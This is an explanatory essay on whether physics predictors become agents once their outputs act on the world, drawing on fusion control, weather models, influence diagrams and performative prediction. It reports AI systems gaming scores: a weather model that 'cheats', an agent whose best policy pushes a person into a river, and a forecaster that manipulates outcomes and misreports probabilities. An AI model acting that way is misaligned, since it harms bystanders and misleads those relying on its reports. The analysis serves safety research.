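# Physical prediction systems and physical control systems: whether acting on the world brings back agency

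## Predictors, controllers and the feedback loop

A physical prediction system, such as a weather model, estimates what some part of the physical world is doing or will do next. A physical control system, such as a thermostat that switches on a boiler, sends commands to devices that change some part of the physical world. Engineers now build both kinds with machine learning, and in one fusion experiment in San Diego the same neural network did both jobs.

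The machine there, DIII-D, holds plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) in a magnetic field. Its plasmas are prone to tearing modes, instabilities in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects so that heat leaks out. The worst end the plasma. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained a network on records of 6,050 plasma runs, or "shots", 1,476 of which contained a tearing mode. It outputs the probability that a mode will start within a chosen time. In shot 199597, the network ran but nobody acted on its output. It gave a warning 2.3 seconds into the shot, and a tearing mode began at 2.7 seconds.

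In shot 199606 the team kept the same conditions and connected the network to the heating through a short hand-written rule, which *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes. When the predicted probability rises above 10 per cent, for example, one of the machine's microwave heaters swings its beam to the layer of plasma where the mode would form. Above 20 per cent a second heater does the same, and so on. No tearing mode appeared in that shot or in two others with the same set-up. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) reports that the team held every other control constant. The new aim of the beams is therefore the likely cause, though three shots are a small sample.

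The network did the same calculation with the same parameters in both cases. The only differences between forecasting and intervening were a few lines of ordinary code and some movable mirrors.

That difference may matter for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which are systems that pursue goals. Agents may acquire instrumental incentives, which are reasons to influence other things because doing so helps them reach their goals. A pure predictor of physics seems to have neither goals nor such incentives. The claim at issue is that a system becomes an agent, with incentives the predictor lacked, once its outputs physically affect the world and the world's response returns as input.

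### Why a tokamak needs constant correction

DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot fusion plasma with magnetic fields. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Tokamaks* describes how one set of coils makes a field that runs the long way round the ring, a magnet in the middle adds a field that runs the short way round, and the two combine into a twisted field that holds the particles. Further coils shape and position the plasma. Physicists like to stretch it vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat better, but *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) notes that the taller the plasma, the faster any vertical displacement grows. For DIII-D, *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) gives growth rates of 100 to 400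 per second, which means that a small displacement nearly triples every 2.5 to 10 milliseconds. Delays in the hardware and software have to be some 30 to 100 times shorter than that. A focused human operator responds in seconds, as one of the DIII-D researchers told SciTechDaily, so the corrections have to be automatic. The heating loop that averted the tearing modes runs about every 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). That is fast enough for an instability with a few hundred milliseconds of warning but too slow for the vertical displacements, which separate, faster magnetic controllers correct.

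### The parts of the loop

A predictor outputs an estimate of a physical quantity or event, and its designers score it by its accuracy. Examples include the tearing-mode network and a model that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall. A controller outputs a command to an actuator, a device that changes the physical world in response, such as a magnet coil, heater, valve or motor. Sensors, such as the thermometer in a thermostat or the magnetic probes around a plasma, supply the measurements.

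A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as turning the boiler on below 19 degrees. The policy that Degrave and colleagues ran on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, is a neural network that takes in measurements and target values and outputs voltages for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator and then used it as a frozen policy, meaning that its parameters no longer changed once it was in use. The network still responded to every new measurement with a new set of voltages, but it did not learn from the results.

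In a closed loop, such as a thermostat's, outputs change the world and sensors feed the result back as input. An open loop lacks this feedback, so a garden sprinkler on a timer runs even when it's raining. *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of how much the feedback matters. A learned policy used camera feedback to steer a droplet along an L-shaped track in 404 motor commands over about 20 seconds. The researchers then replayed the same commands without camera feedback. The droplet stayed close to its earlier path along the first straight, then went off course at the corner and stopped.

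Real machines combine the two arrangements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the distinction "a design spectrum rather than a dichotomy", because a pre-planned movement may run inside a slower feedback loop.

A controller's horizon is how far ahead its objective counts consequences. Preheating a house at dusk does nothing for a boiler controller's objective if the horizon is ten minutes, but may improve it a good deal if the horizon is twelve hours. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against equating a short horizon with an open loop. A problem with a finite horizon can yield a rule that responds to every new measurement, while a problem with an infinite horizon may yield only a fixed plan if it is solved for a single starting point.

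### A system in one line

Much of this already shows in a system small enough to work through by hand:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the deviation from target at step t, for instance how many centimetres too high a plasma sits, u(t) is the command, and w(t) is a random disturbance, new at every step, with average zero and variance 1. With no commands and no disturbances, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2, so a deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and about 6.2 after ten steps. A factor of this size is realistic. Degrave and colleagues sent commands 10,000 times a second to stabilise a plasma whose vertical instability grew at more than 1,400 per second, or about 15 per cent between commands.

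The disturbances grow too. Over ten steps without commands, their variances add up to 1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44⁹, or about 85, which gives a standard deviation of 9.2. The disturbances alone can therefore push the system further from its target than the original deviation would.

A predictor for this system takes x(t) and u(t) and outputs an estimate of x(t+1). A controller takes x(t) and outputs u(t). Suppose the designer of an open-loop controller knows the deviation starts at 1. The controller can send −1.2 at the first step and nothing afterwards, which cancels the starting deviation exactly but does not reduce the scatter of 9.2. A closed-loop controller receives the current x at every step, so it can cancel the growth of each disturbance just after it arrives.

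### Three ways of training

Supervised learning adjusts a model until its outputs match known answers. The tearing-mode network learned this way from examples that each paired measurements from a past shot with a record of whether and when a mode occurred.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise a numerical score, called the reward, that depends on what happens after the policy acts. Nobody supplies the right actions. Sutton and Barto explain in the *Introduction* to their reinforcement learning textbook that the learner has to find out which actions yield the most reward by trying them, and that an action may affect the next situation and all later rewards.

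Imitation learning adjusts a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that this turns control back into a supervised problem, with the demonstrator's command as the known answer. The demonstrator may be a person or a slow, compute-intensive program that engineers want to replace with a fast copy.

### Actuators, loops and outcomes

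People arguing about physical AI tend to conflate having actuators, being in a closed loop, and being trained on outcomes. Examples from fusion research alone are enough to show that these are three separate properties.

| System | Commands actuators | Closed loop while in use | Trained on the results of its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tearing-mode network, output unused | No | No | No |
| Tearing-mode network plus threshold rule | Yes | Yes | No |
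| Predictor of bursts at the plasma's edge | No | Yes | No |
| Ramp-down plan for TCV | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coil policy on TCV | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, training on outcomes means training on the results of the system's own outputs. The coil policy was trained this way, through reinforcement learning in a simulator, where its reward depended on what its voltages did to the simulated plasma. The ramp-down plan came from the same kind of training. The tearing-mode network learned from outcomes only in a broader sense, since its training data recorded what each plasma went on to do. Those plasmas had run their course before the network existed, so its outputs could not affect the records.

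The burst predictor is hard to classify. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* lists its actuator as "None", and the model by itself only outputs a probability. In the experiment, though, a separate, existing program used that probability to decide how to adjust the machine, so the predictor was part of a closed loop despite having no actuator of its own. Whether a model is in a closed loop therefore depends on how it is connected to other systems, which may not be clear from the model's design.

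The ramp-down plan has no feedback loop during a shot. Shutting down a tokamak's plasma safely means lowering its current without crossing any of several stability limits. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in a simulator to find good schedules for the current, the plasma's shape and the heating power, then programmed them into the machine by hand. TCV's ordinary controllers followed the schedules, and nothing trained on the reward responded to measurements during the shot. Wang and colleagues consider this offline use easier to apply in safety-critical settings than real-time reinforcement learning. Between experiments, however, they retrained their plasma model on the new shots and computed new schedules, so the researchers themselves closed a feedback loop over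 days.

### Why physics looked safe

Confining a powerful AI to physics appeals to people who want its scientific benefits without a powerful agent. A model trained only on pressures, temperatures and currents learns nothing about human psychology or the computers it runs on, so it has little it could use to deceive or resist anyone. Its output is only a number until somebody acts on it. Its forecasts are scored against what happened, such as whether a tearing mode appeared, and when those outcomes come from a fixed archive of past shots, the model cannot improve its score by changing the plasma.

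Only one of these comforts, the system's ignorance of people, comes from the subject matter, and the rest depend on the system being a predictor. A controller confined to the same physics loses them, because its outputs move coils and beams and, if it is trained by reward, the effects of its commands shaped its parameters. So people who hope that a physics-only system would be safe usually have a predictor in mind, even where their wording would also cover a controller.

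That does not make every controller an agent. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the site that accompanies Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, defines feedback as requiring only two dynamical systems that influence each other. Its examples include ecosystems and the global environment, where nobody has installed a controller. Roboticists also require more than a feedback loop before they call a machine autonomous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) classes a welding robot as automation, even though it often needs closed-loop control to reach the required precision, because engineers have arranged the factory around it so that few surprises occur. The text reserves "autonomy" for machines that have to make their own decisions in surroundings that nobody has prepared for them.

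## What prediction and control are trained to achieve

The tearing-mode network learned from a fixed archive, while the coil policy on TCV learned from the results of its own commands. This difference appears in a single place in the formulas for the two objectives, and much of the argument about agency depends on it.

### The two objectives

Training a predictor means searching for the parameters θ (in a neural network, its adjustable weights) that minimise the expected forecast error:

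L(θ) = E[(y − f(z; θ))²], where each pair (z, y) comes from D

D is the recorded data, z is a set of measurements, and y is what happened next. f(z; θ) is the model's forecast from z, and E is an average over the data. Designers measure error differently for yes-or-no events such as tearing modes, but the formula has the same form.

Training a controller by reward means searching for the θ that maximises the expected total reward:

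J(θ) = E[r(x(0), u(0)) + r(x(1), u(1)) + … + r(x(T), u(T))], where each trajectory comes from p(θ)

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states x and commands u, r is the reward for one step, and T is the horizon. The distribution p(θ) gives the probability of each trajectory, which is a product of many terms:

p(x(0)) × π(u(0) given x(0); θ) × p(x(1) given x(0), u(0)) × π(u(1) given x(1); θ) × …

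The π terms are the policy, which sets the probability of each command in each state. The p terms are the physics, which sets the probability of the next state given the present state and command. Because the two alternate, every command helps determine the policy's next input state.

In L, θ appears only in the forecast, and D stays the same whatever the model outputs, whereas in J, θ also affects the distribution being averaged over. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines the value of a policy as the expected total score under probabilities that depend on the policy. Training can therefore lower L only by improving the forecasts, but it can raise J either by finding better commands for the situations that arise or by finding commands that lead to situations where high rewards are easier to get.

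Neither formula refers to physics or actuators. Imitation training has the form of L, even though it produces a controller. A predictor whose published forecasts change what they forecast can end up with an objective like J if its designers keep training it on the results.

### The small system, solved

The one-line system from earlier shows how far apart the two objectives can be:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

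The best forecast of x(t+1) from x(t) and u(t) is 1.2 x(t) + u(t). Its error is the random disturbance w(t), so the error variance is 1 whether x(t) is 0 or 50.

Suppose the controller's cost at each step is x² + u², which penalizes both deviation and effort, and its reward is the negative of that cost. Problems like this, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, are called linear quadratic regulator problems. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that they are the simplest non-trivial optimal control problems and uses them as a baseline for comparing reinforcement learning methods.

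Working backwards from the end solves such a problem. With one step left, the command cannot change the present x and adds u² to the cost, so the best command is zero and the remaining cost is x². With two steps left, the command also affects the next deviation, so the best command minimises u² + (1.2x + u)². This gives u = −0.6x and an expected remaining cost of 1.72x² plus a constant for the disturbance.

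The same step repeats. If the remaining cost from the next state onwards is P times the square of that state, plus a constant, then the best command now is

u = −Kx, with K = 1.2P / (1 + P)

and the coefficient of x² one step earlier is 1 + 1.44P / (1 + P). The number K is called the gain. It is 0 with one step left, 0.6 with two, 0.76 with three and 0.79 from four steps onwards. So all of this controller's effort comes from its horizon: if only the present step counted, it would do nothing.

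Over a long horizon P settles at the value that reproduces itself:

P = 1 + 1.44P / (1 + P), or P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0

This equation is a one-dimensional Riccati equation, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* derives the version for many variables by the same backward recursion. The positive solution is P = 1.95, which gives a gain of 0.79. The closed loop multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41 at each step, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.41 and then to 0.17.

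The size of the disturbances plays no part in the gain. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, a set of lecture slides, calls it strange that the best policy is the same as in a world without noise. Noise does raise the bill. In the long run each step costs P times the variance of the disturbance, which here is 1.95. Other gains do worse:

| Gain K | Factor per step | Average x² | Average u² | Cost per step |
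|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | grows without limit | 0 | grows without limit |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.44 |

A gain of 1.2 cancels the whole deviation at every step and holds x closest to the target, but it increases the penalty on commands by more than it reduces the penalty on deviations.

An engineer who solves the Riccati equation must first know or estimate the system's coefficient, 1.2. *On the Global Convergence of Actor-Critic* (2019) explains that reinforcement learning can work on the same problem without a model. Both methods seek the same gain, 0.79.

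A starting deviation of 10 adds 1.95 × 10², or 195, to the controller's expected future cost but nothing to the forecaster's expected error.

That indifference arises partly because the disturbance in this example is equally strong everywhere. If it grew with distance from the target, forecasts would be worse when x was large, and the forecaster would score better in a world where x stayed small. Real plasmas are probably also harder to predict in some conditions than in others. But the forecaster still could not keep x small, because x(t+1) does not depend on the forecast. This lack of influence, unlike the indifference, holds for archive-trained predictors in general, and the influence diagrams described below make it precise.

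### Estimating and controlling as separate jobs

So far the controller has received x exactly, but real sensors add noise. Suppose that each measurement equals x plus an error with variance 1. The standard tool for estimating x is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from its last estimate and the latest command, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. In this system the best correction moves it 66 per cent of the way, and the remaining error has a variance of 0.66.

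The best controller applies the old gain to this estimate, so u equals −0.79 times the estimate. Sensor noise raises the long-run cost from 1.95 to 3.18 per step, and no change to the gain would lower it. This is an instance of the separation principle. For a linear system with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, engineers can design the estimator without knowing the cost and design the gain as though the state were known exactly, and the combination will still be optimal. A closely related term, certainty equivalence, means acting on an estimate as though it were the truth.

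Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, note that the two gains come from a pair of "dual" Riccati equations. In the small system they are the same equation, so the variance of the filter's prediction just before each measurement is also 1.95.

The principle works because the filter receives the command as an input. A command of −2 moves the true state and the predicted state by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. Steering harder or more gently therefore does not make the state easier to estimate. Georgiou and Lindquist report that early authors often assumed this in continuous time, where it needs proof because a nonlinear control law might conceivably extract extra information from the measurements. The difficulty does not arise in discrete time, which is the case here.

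This matters for the question of agency because it shows that a controller can contain a complete predictor. The Kalman filter's accuracy doesn't depend on the controller's goal. If the engineers move the target from 0 to 50, the filter stays the same, and only the rule that turns estimates into commands has to change. In this class of systems, then, only that rule, which is one multiplication in the example, makes the system pursue one outcome over another.

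The division no longer holds when commands affect how much the controller can learn. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces this idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who observed that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer it and probe it, that is, disturb it to find out how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control.

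Nobody can learn how strong a heater is while it is off. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, in which each measurement equals an unknown strength times the command, plus noise. If the variance of the strength estimate is 1, a command of 0 leaves it unchanged, a command of 1 halves it and a command of 3 cuts it to 0.1. A large command may therefore be worthwhile even if it makes control worse in the short term, because it makes later commands better.

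In Corva's example, the command affects how accurately the sensor measures the state, much as walking closer to a sign makes it easier to read. The sensor's noise variance is 1 + x², where x is the state, so readings get worse further from zero. Just before the measurement, the state's variance is 2. If the command keeps the expected state at 0, the noise variance there is 1, and the measurement reduces the state's variance to 0.67. If it moves the expected state to 2, the noise variance is 5, and the measurement reduces the state's variance only to 1.43.

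*A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) gives the general rule that when observations depend on the control policy, estimation and control can't be separated, and the controller has to trade immediate costs against information. There are exceptions. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that certainty equivalence is optimal for linear systems with quadratic cost only if commands don't affect the uncertainty, but Derpich and Yüksel found an error in that argument and gave a counterexample. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson show that, at least for a single step of the backward recursion, exceptions are possible because a command may change what the controller learns without changing its expected future cost, in which case the controller has no reason to probe.

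Probing is a clear case of influencing something to improve a later score, and a predictor trained on an archive does nothing comparable.

### Causal influence diagrams

The examples so far relied on solving the system, which is impossible for most real ones. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a rough diagram of what affects what.

The sketch is a causal influence diagram. It has a node for the decision, one or more nodes for the score (called utility), and a node for every other variable of interest. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and arrows into the decision show what information is available when the system makes it. Arrows cannot form a loop, so the state now and the state a moment later need separate nodes.

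An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence a variable X in order to improve the score. The formal definition compares the expected score under an optimal policy with the expected score if the system made the same decision but X took the value it would have had under some other decision. The incentive exists if the two scores differ for every optimal policy.

In the small system, for example, with two steps left and a starting deviation of 2, the best command is −1.2, which gives an expected next deviation of 1.2 and an expected total cost of 7.88. If the command and its penalty stay the same but the next deviation is what it would have been with no command, 2.4 on average, the expected total cost rises to 12.2. The command is worth its penalty because it changes the next state, so there is an incentive on the next state.

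Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on from X to the score. The chain is necessary because without it, either the decision can't change X or changing X can't change the score. Proving that the chain is sufficient requires an example for every diagram that contains one. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, construct these examples by having each variable along the chain copy the one before it, so that the decision is passed through X to the score.

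For a forecaster, the decision is the forecast. The current state has an arrow to the forecast, because the forecaster measures it, and another to the next state. The score compares the forecast with the next state, so both have arrows to the score. The forecast has no other outgoing arrow, so no chain runs from it through the next state to the score, and the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

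For a controller, the decision is the command. As before, the state has arrows to the decision and to the next state. This time the command also has an arrow to the next state, and the next state has an arrow to the score. This path from command to score makes an incentive on the next state possible, and the calculation above shows that the incentive exists.

Engineers build a plasma controller to influence the plasma, so its incentive to control the plasma's position is intended. Theorems about power-seeking make the much stronger claim that many different objectives favour acquiring the same general-purpose resources.

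The diagrams also distinguish whether a variable affects a system's score from whether the system can influence it. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately but has no move that makes this happen. Similarly, calmer weather would improve the score of a forecaster in a turbulent world, but its forecasts do not calm the weather.

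The reverse case, where a system affects the world but its training score does not depend on that effect, is closer to the claim about closing the loop. When the DIII-D team connected the tearing-mode network to the microwave heaters, the network's output could affect the plasma through the heaters. But its training score came from earlier shots and did not depend on that plasma, so the diagram of its training allows no instrumental control incentive on the plasma. By this test, an incentive requires both a physical effect and a score that depends on it. A controller scored only on the present step also fails the test, because its command changes the next state but its score does not include that state.

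Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that changing only the reward can change an agent's best policy. In their simplest simulation, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and one of the available moves pushes the person into a river. Under the ordinary reward, the best policy is to push the person and take the short way. The researchers then kept the moves and their physical effects the same, but computed the reward as though the person were still on the path whatever the agent did. The best policy became the long way round.

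The same paper extends the method to problems with many steps. It treats one action as the decision and fixes in advance the policy that will choose all the later ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that the choice of a whole policy can also count as the single decision. For the coil policy on TCV, the decision would then be the network's parameters, and a chain would run from them to the voltages, then to the simulated plasma, and then to the reward. Where separation fails, another chain runs from a command to the quality of later measurements, then to the later commands based on them, and then to the score.

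### From incentive to behaviour

A chain of arrows shows that an incentive is possible but gives little indication of its strength. If the penalty for each command in the small system were 100u² instead of u², the best gain would fall from 0.79 to 0.38, but the diagram would not change. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strengths of incentives. The 2019 paper adds that a graph can overstate incentives, since some combinations of numbers produce none even where a chain exists.

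The answer also depends on the diagram. Finding no chain is reassuring only if the designers have drawn every arrow that matters. The 2019 paper mentions that players have made a Super Mario game run arbitrary computer code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A diagram based on the rules of the game would have no arrow from the moves to the program that keeps the score, so it would leave out this possibility.

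A system can affect something even if it has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed their drift but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a heater controller scored only on the temperature of one room may warm the room next door.

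The largest gap is between the training problem and the trained network. The definition concerns optimal policies, and Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour because it assumes a system "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Training may produce a network that falls well short of this. In the small system, an untrained network that outputs zero whatever it observes has the same diagram as one that has learned the gain of 0.79, but only the trained network counteracts deviations. Telling them apart requires testing the networks themselves, for instance by raising x by 1 and checking whether the command drops by 0.79.

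## Whether a physics predictor has a stake in what happens

The influence diagrams show that a forecaster trained on past weather has no incentive to change the weather. Working weather models differ from that forecaster in three ways that each look a little like a controller's feedback loop. They take their own outputs as inputs, they run on live data, and their makers retrain them on records from years when earlier versions were already in use.

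### How a learned weather model works

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the global model that Google now runs. The model starts from two estimates of the state of the whole atmosphere, six hours apart, and twelve satellite images taken an hour apart. The estimates, which meteorologists call analyses, come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines observations with a physics-based simulation. The model predicts the next six hours of weather from these inputs.

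To look further ahead, the model uses its own forecast as the new state of the atmosphere and predicts the next six hours. Sixty such steps, known as a rollout, make a 15-day forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes the same procedure for ECMWF's own learned model.

WeatherNext 3 does this 64 times, with different random noise inside the network each time, to produce an ensemble of 64 possible futures. If 16 of them have rain in Lyon on the tenth day, the forecast probability of rain there is 25 per cent.

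Training minimises a measure of error called the continuous ranked probability score. For one place and time, it takes the average distance between the ensemble members and what happened, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of members. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 19 degrees. Members at 14 and 18 degrees are on average 3 degrees off and lie 4 degrees apart, so they score 3 − 2 = 1. Two members that both predict 16 degrees are also 3 degrees off, but score 3 because they show no uncertainty. On average, the score is lowest when the spread of the members matches the real spread of outcomes.

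The training data combine a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1959 to 2015, ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to June 2026, and satellite, rainfall, weather-station and cyclone records. In tests on 2024 data, Rasp and colleagues found upper-air errors about 5 per cent lower than the previous version's. That gives about six more hours of warning at the same accuracy, a little over a year after the previous version came out, whereas forecasting traditionally gained about a day per decade. Over six weeks in summer 2026, the model beat ECMWF's learned ensemble by about 10 per cent on average in the first week of the forecast. At weather stations left out of the training data, its short-range temperature errors were up to 40 per cent lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

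National weather services use such models too. *AICON* (2026) reports that the German service put its own into full operational use in March 2026.

### Loops that never reach the weather

In a rollout, outputs return as inputs, but they do so inside the computer. The atmosphere takes no part in it.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which sets out the method behind WeatherNext, describes a last stage of training on rollouts of up to eight steps. The error is averaged over all the steps, and the adjustments account for how each forecast affects later ones. Training may therefore shape this evening's forecast partly by its effect on tomorrow's score. In a controller, that would be a horizon longer than one step. Here, though, this evening's forecast can change tomorrow's forecast but not tomorrow's weather, which comes from the archive. The German weather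 service tried multi-step training and dropped it, which did not change its model's influence on the weather.

Training exploits weaknesses in the score. Rasp and colleagues found faint hexagons in some of the rainfall maps, matching the grid the network uses for its internal calculations. The score judges each place and time separately, so training can improve it while making the overall pattern worse. They say this allows the model to "cheat". The pressure to score well distorted the forecast maps because the network's outputs determine them, but it could not change the archived storms, which don't depend on those outputs.

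Retraining a weather model on newer records would matter if the forecasts of earlier versions had changed the weather in those records, but weather does not respond to forecasts. This protection is separate from the one provided by the model's training, which compares its outputs with outcomes that they cannot alter.

The second protection depends on what the model forecasts. Publishing a forecast does not change a hurricane's path, but it changes how many people are in that path, because people evacuate. A model that forecasts casualties from the same storm therefore has only the first protection.

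### Consequence-invariant training

The first protection is the basis of a general safety proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a powerful predictor with no preferences about the world. The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, such as "this valve will fail before March", and returns the probability that it is true, rather than simulating the physics. Its training data separate direct observations from claims, and the target is the probability that follows from those data and a set of starting assumptions.

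The central requirement in Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's deployed outputs never influence how engineers adjust or select it. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and the milder practice of choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how accurate each proved after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast how actions would change the world, including the publication of its own answers, but they explain that causing those changes does not improve its score on the training objective.

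Bengio and colleagues leave one route open from deployment back to training. Engineers can add what they observe after release to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

The paper also gives a mathematical definition, based on exchanging futures that are equally likely given the past. In one example, a marker moves one place left or right along a line at every step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them. Left and right are interchangeable here, so an invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts 0.6 when the marker is three places left of zero, it must forecast 0.4 when the marker is three places right. Such a predictor therefore cannot drive the marker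 to position 5 from both sides.

Bengio and colleagues point out, however, that it can drive the marker to zero. This is a large exception in the comparison with controllers, because the best controller in the one-line system, with its command of −0.79x, did exactly this, pushing back towards zero equally hard from either side. The mathematical property alone would not exclude a predictor that regulates something in this way, so the ban on rewarding consequences has to exclude one. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the property and the ban to future research.

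### When people act on the forecast

Electricity load, the total power that customers draw, is also a physical quantity, but it depends on what people do. Load forecasts support decisions about buying power, scheduling power stations and setting aside reserves (*ElecLoad*, 2026). These decisions change the supply, and the load can also respond if prices depend on the forecast. *Analysis and Implementation of a Hourly Billing Mechanism for Demand Response Management* (2017) models a company that forecasts the load that customers cannot move to another hour, then uses this forecast to work out when flexible customers will draw their power. In such a scheme, the forecast of one part of the load changes the other part, and a published forecast of the total would be self-affecting, meaning that publishing it would change the load.

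Some forecasts that affect what they predict make themselves wrong, as when customers respond to a predicted peak by using power later. Others make themselves right, and sometimes more than one possible forecast would be right if it were issued. Suppose a grid operator schedules power stations to match its published forecast of tomorrow's peak. If the forecast is below 45 gigawatts, the operator schedules few stations, power is expensive, and factories postpone whatever they can. The load then averages 40 gigawatts, with a variance of 1. If the forecast is 45 or more, power is cheap and factories run when they like. The load then averages 50 gigawatts, with a variance of 4.

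A forecast of either 40 or 50 is right on average once the operator has published it. The expected squared error is 1 for the forecast of 40 and 4 for 50.

How the operator trains its model determines whether that difference counts for anything:

| How the operator arrives at a forecast | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on records from years of cheap power | Error of 4 for forecasting 50, 104 for forecasting 40 | 50 |
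| Training on records from years of expensive power | Error of 1 for forecasting 40, 101 for forecasting 50 | 40 |
| Running both versions in similar regions and keeping the more accurate | Error of 1 for forecasting 40, 4 for forecasting 50 | 40 |

When a predictor is trained on fixed records, its forecasts depend on what happened in the past. A forecast of 40 does badly on the records from cheap years because it misses by a further 10 gigawatts. Those records do not show what the load would have been if the operator had published 40, so training never compares the 1 with the 4.

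The trial in two regions makes that comparison. The operator keeps the version that forecasts 40, and factories in the other region begin to postpone work. Demand there falls by 10 gigawatts, though nobody decided that it should. The version won because it brought about a load that is easy to forecast, not because it was better at forecasting. The selection has created the chain of arrows that the diagram test checks for, from the forecast through the load to the score.

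Retraining on new loads falls somewhere in between. A model that forecasts 50 produces loads near 50, so retraining on a year of them gives 50 again. But suppose the operator replaces the forecast every night with that day's load. If the variation follows a bell curve, a load that averages 50 falls below 45 about once in 160 days, and the next forecast is then low. A load that averages 40 varies less and reaches 45 only about once in 3.5 million days. The forecast will therefore drift to the low level and stay there, even though nobody has compared the accuracy of the forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that methods based on retraining may implicitly favour models whose data vary less, and this is one way it could happen. Retraining on a month's average instead of a single day makes the drift negligible in this example. Bengio and colleagues' proposed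 rule of adding new observations to the old ones should have a similar effect.

Somebody still has to choose between 40 and 50 before publishing. Bengio and colleagues require a published forecast to remain the predictor's estimate after the predictor accounts for the publication, and both numbers meet this requirement. The researchers leave the choice to explicit, audited rules outside the predictor. These rules might, for instance, prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This keeps the choice out of a network's weights, where nobody could inspect it, but it is still a choice about how much electricity people use.

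### What retraining and selection reward

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of forecasts that affect what they predict. In the forecasting objective L(θ) from earlier, the data D stay the same whatever the parameters θ are. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the data that result from deploying the model with those parameters. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about. A model is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

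These can be different models. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose heads has a probability of 0.7 when the published forecast is 0.5, and each 0.1 added to the forecast adds 0.02 to the true probability. Publishing 0.7 makes the true probability 0.74. Retraining then gives a forecast of 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 0.75, where it matches the true probability and the expected squared error is 0.1875.

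The optimal forecast is 0.833, but when the forecaster publishes it, the probability of heads is only 0.767. This exaggerated forecast still has an expected squared error of 0.1833, slightly lower than that of the accurate forecast, 0.75. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds. A forecaster selected for low error after publication would therefore influence the coin and misreport its chances. The consistency rule of Bengio and colleagues would accept 0.75 and reject 0.833.

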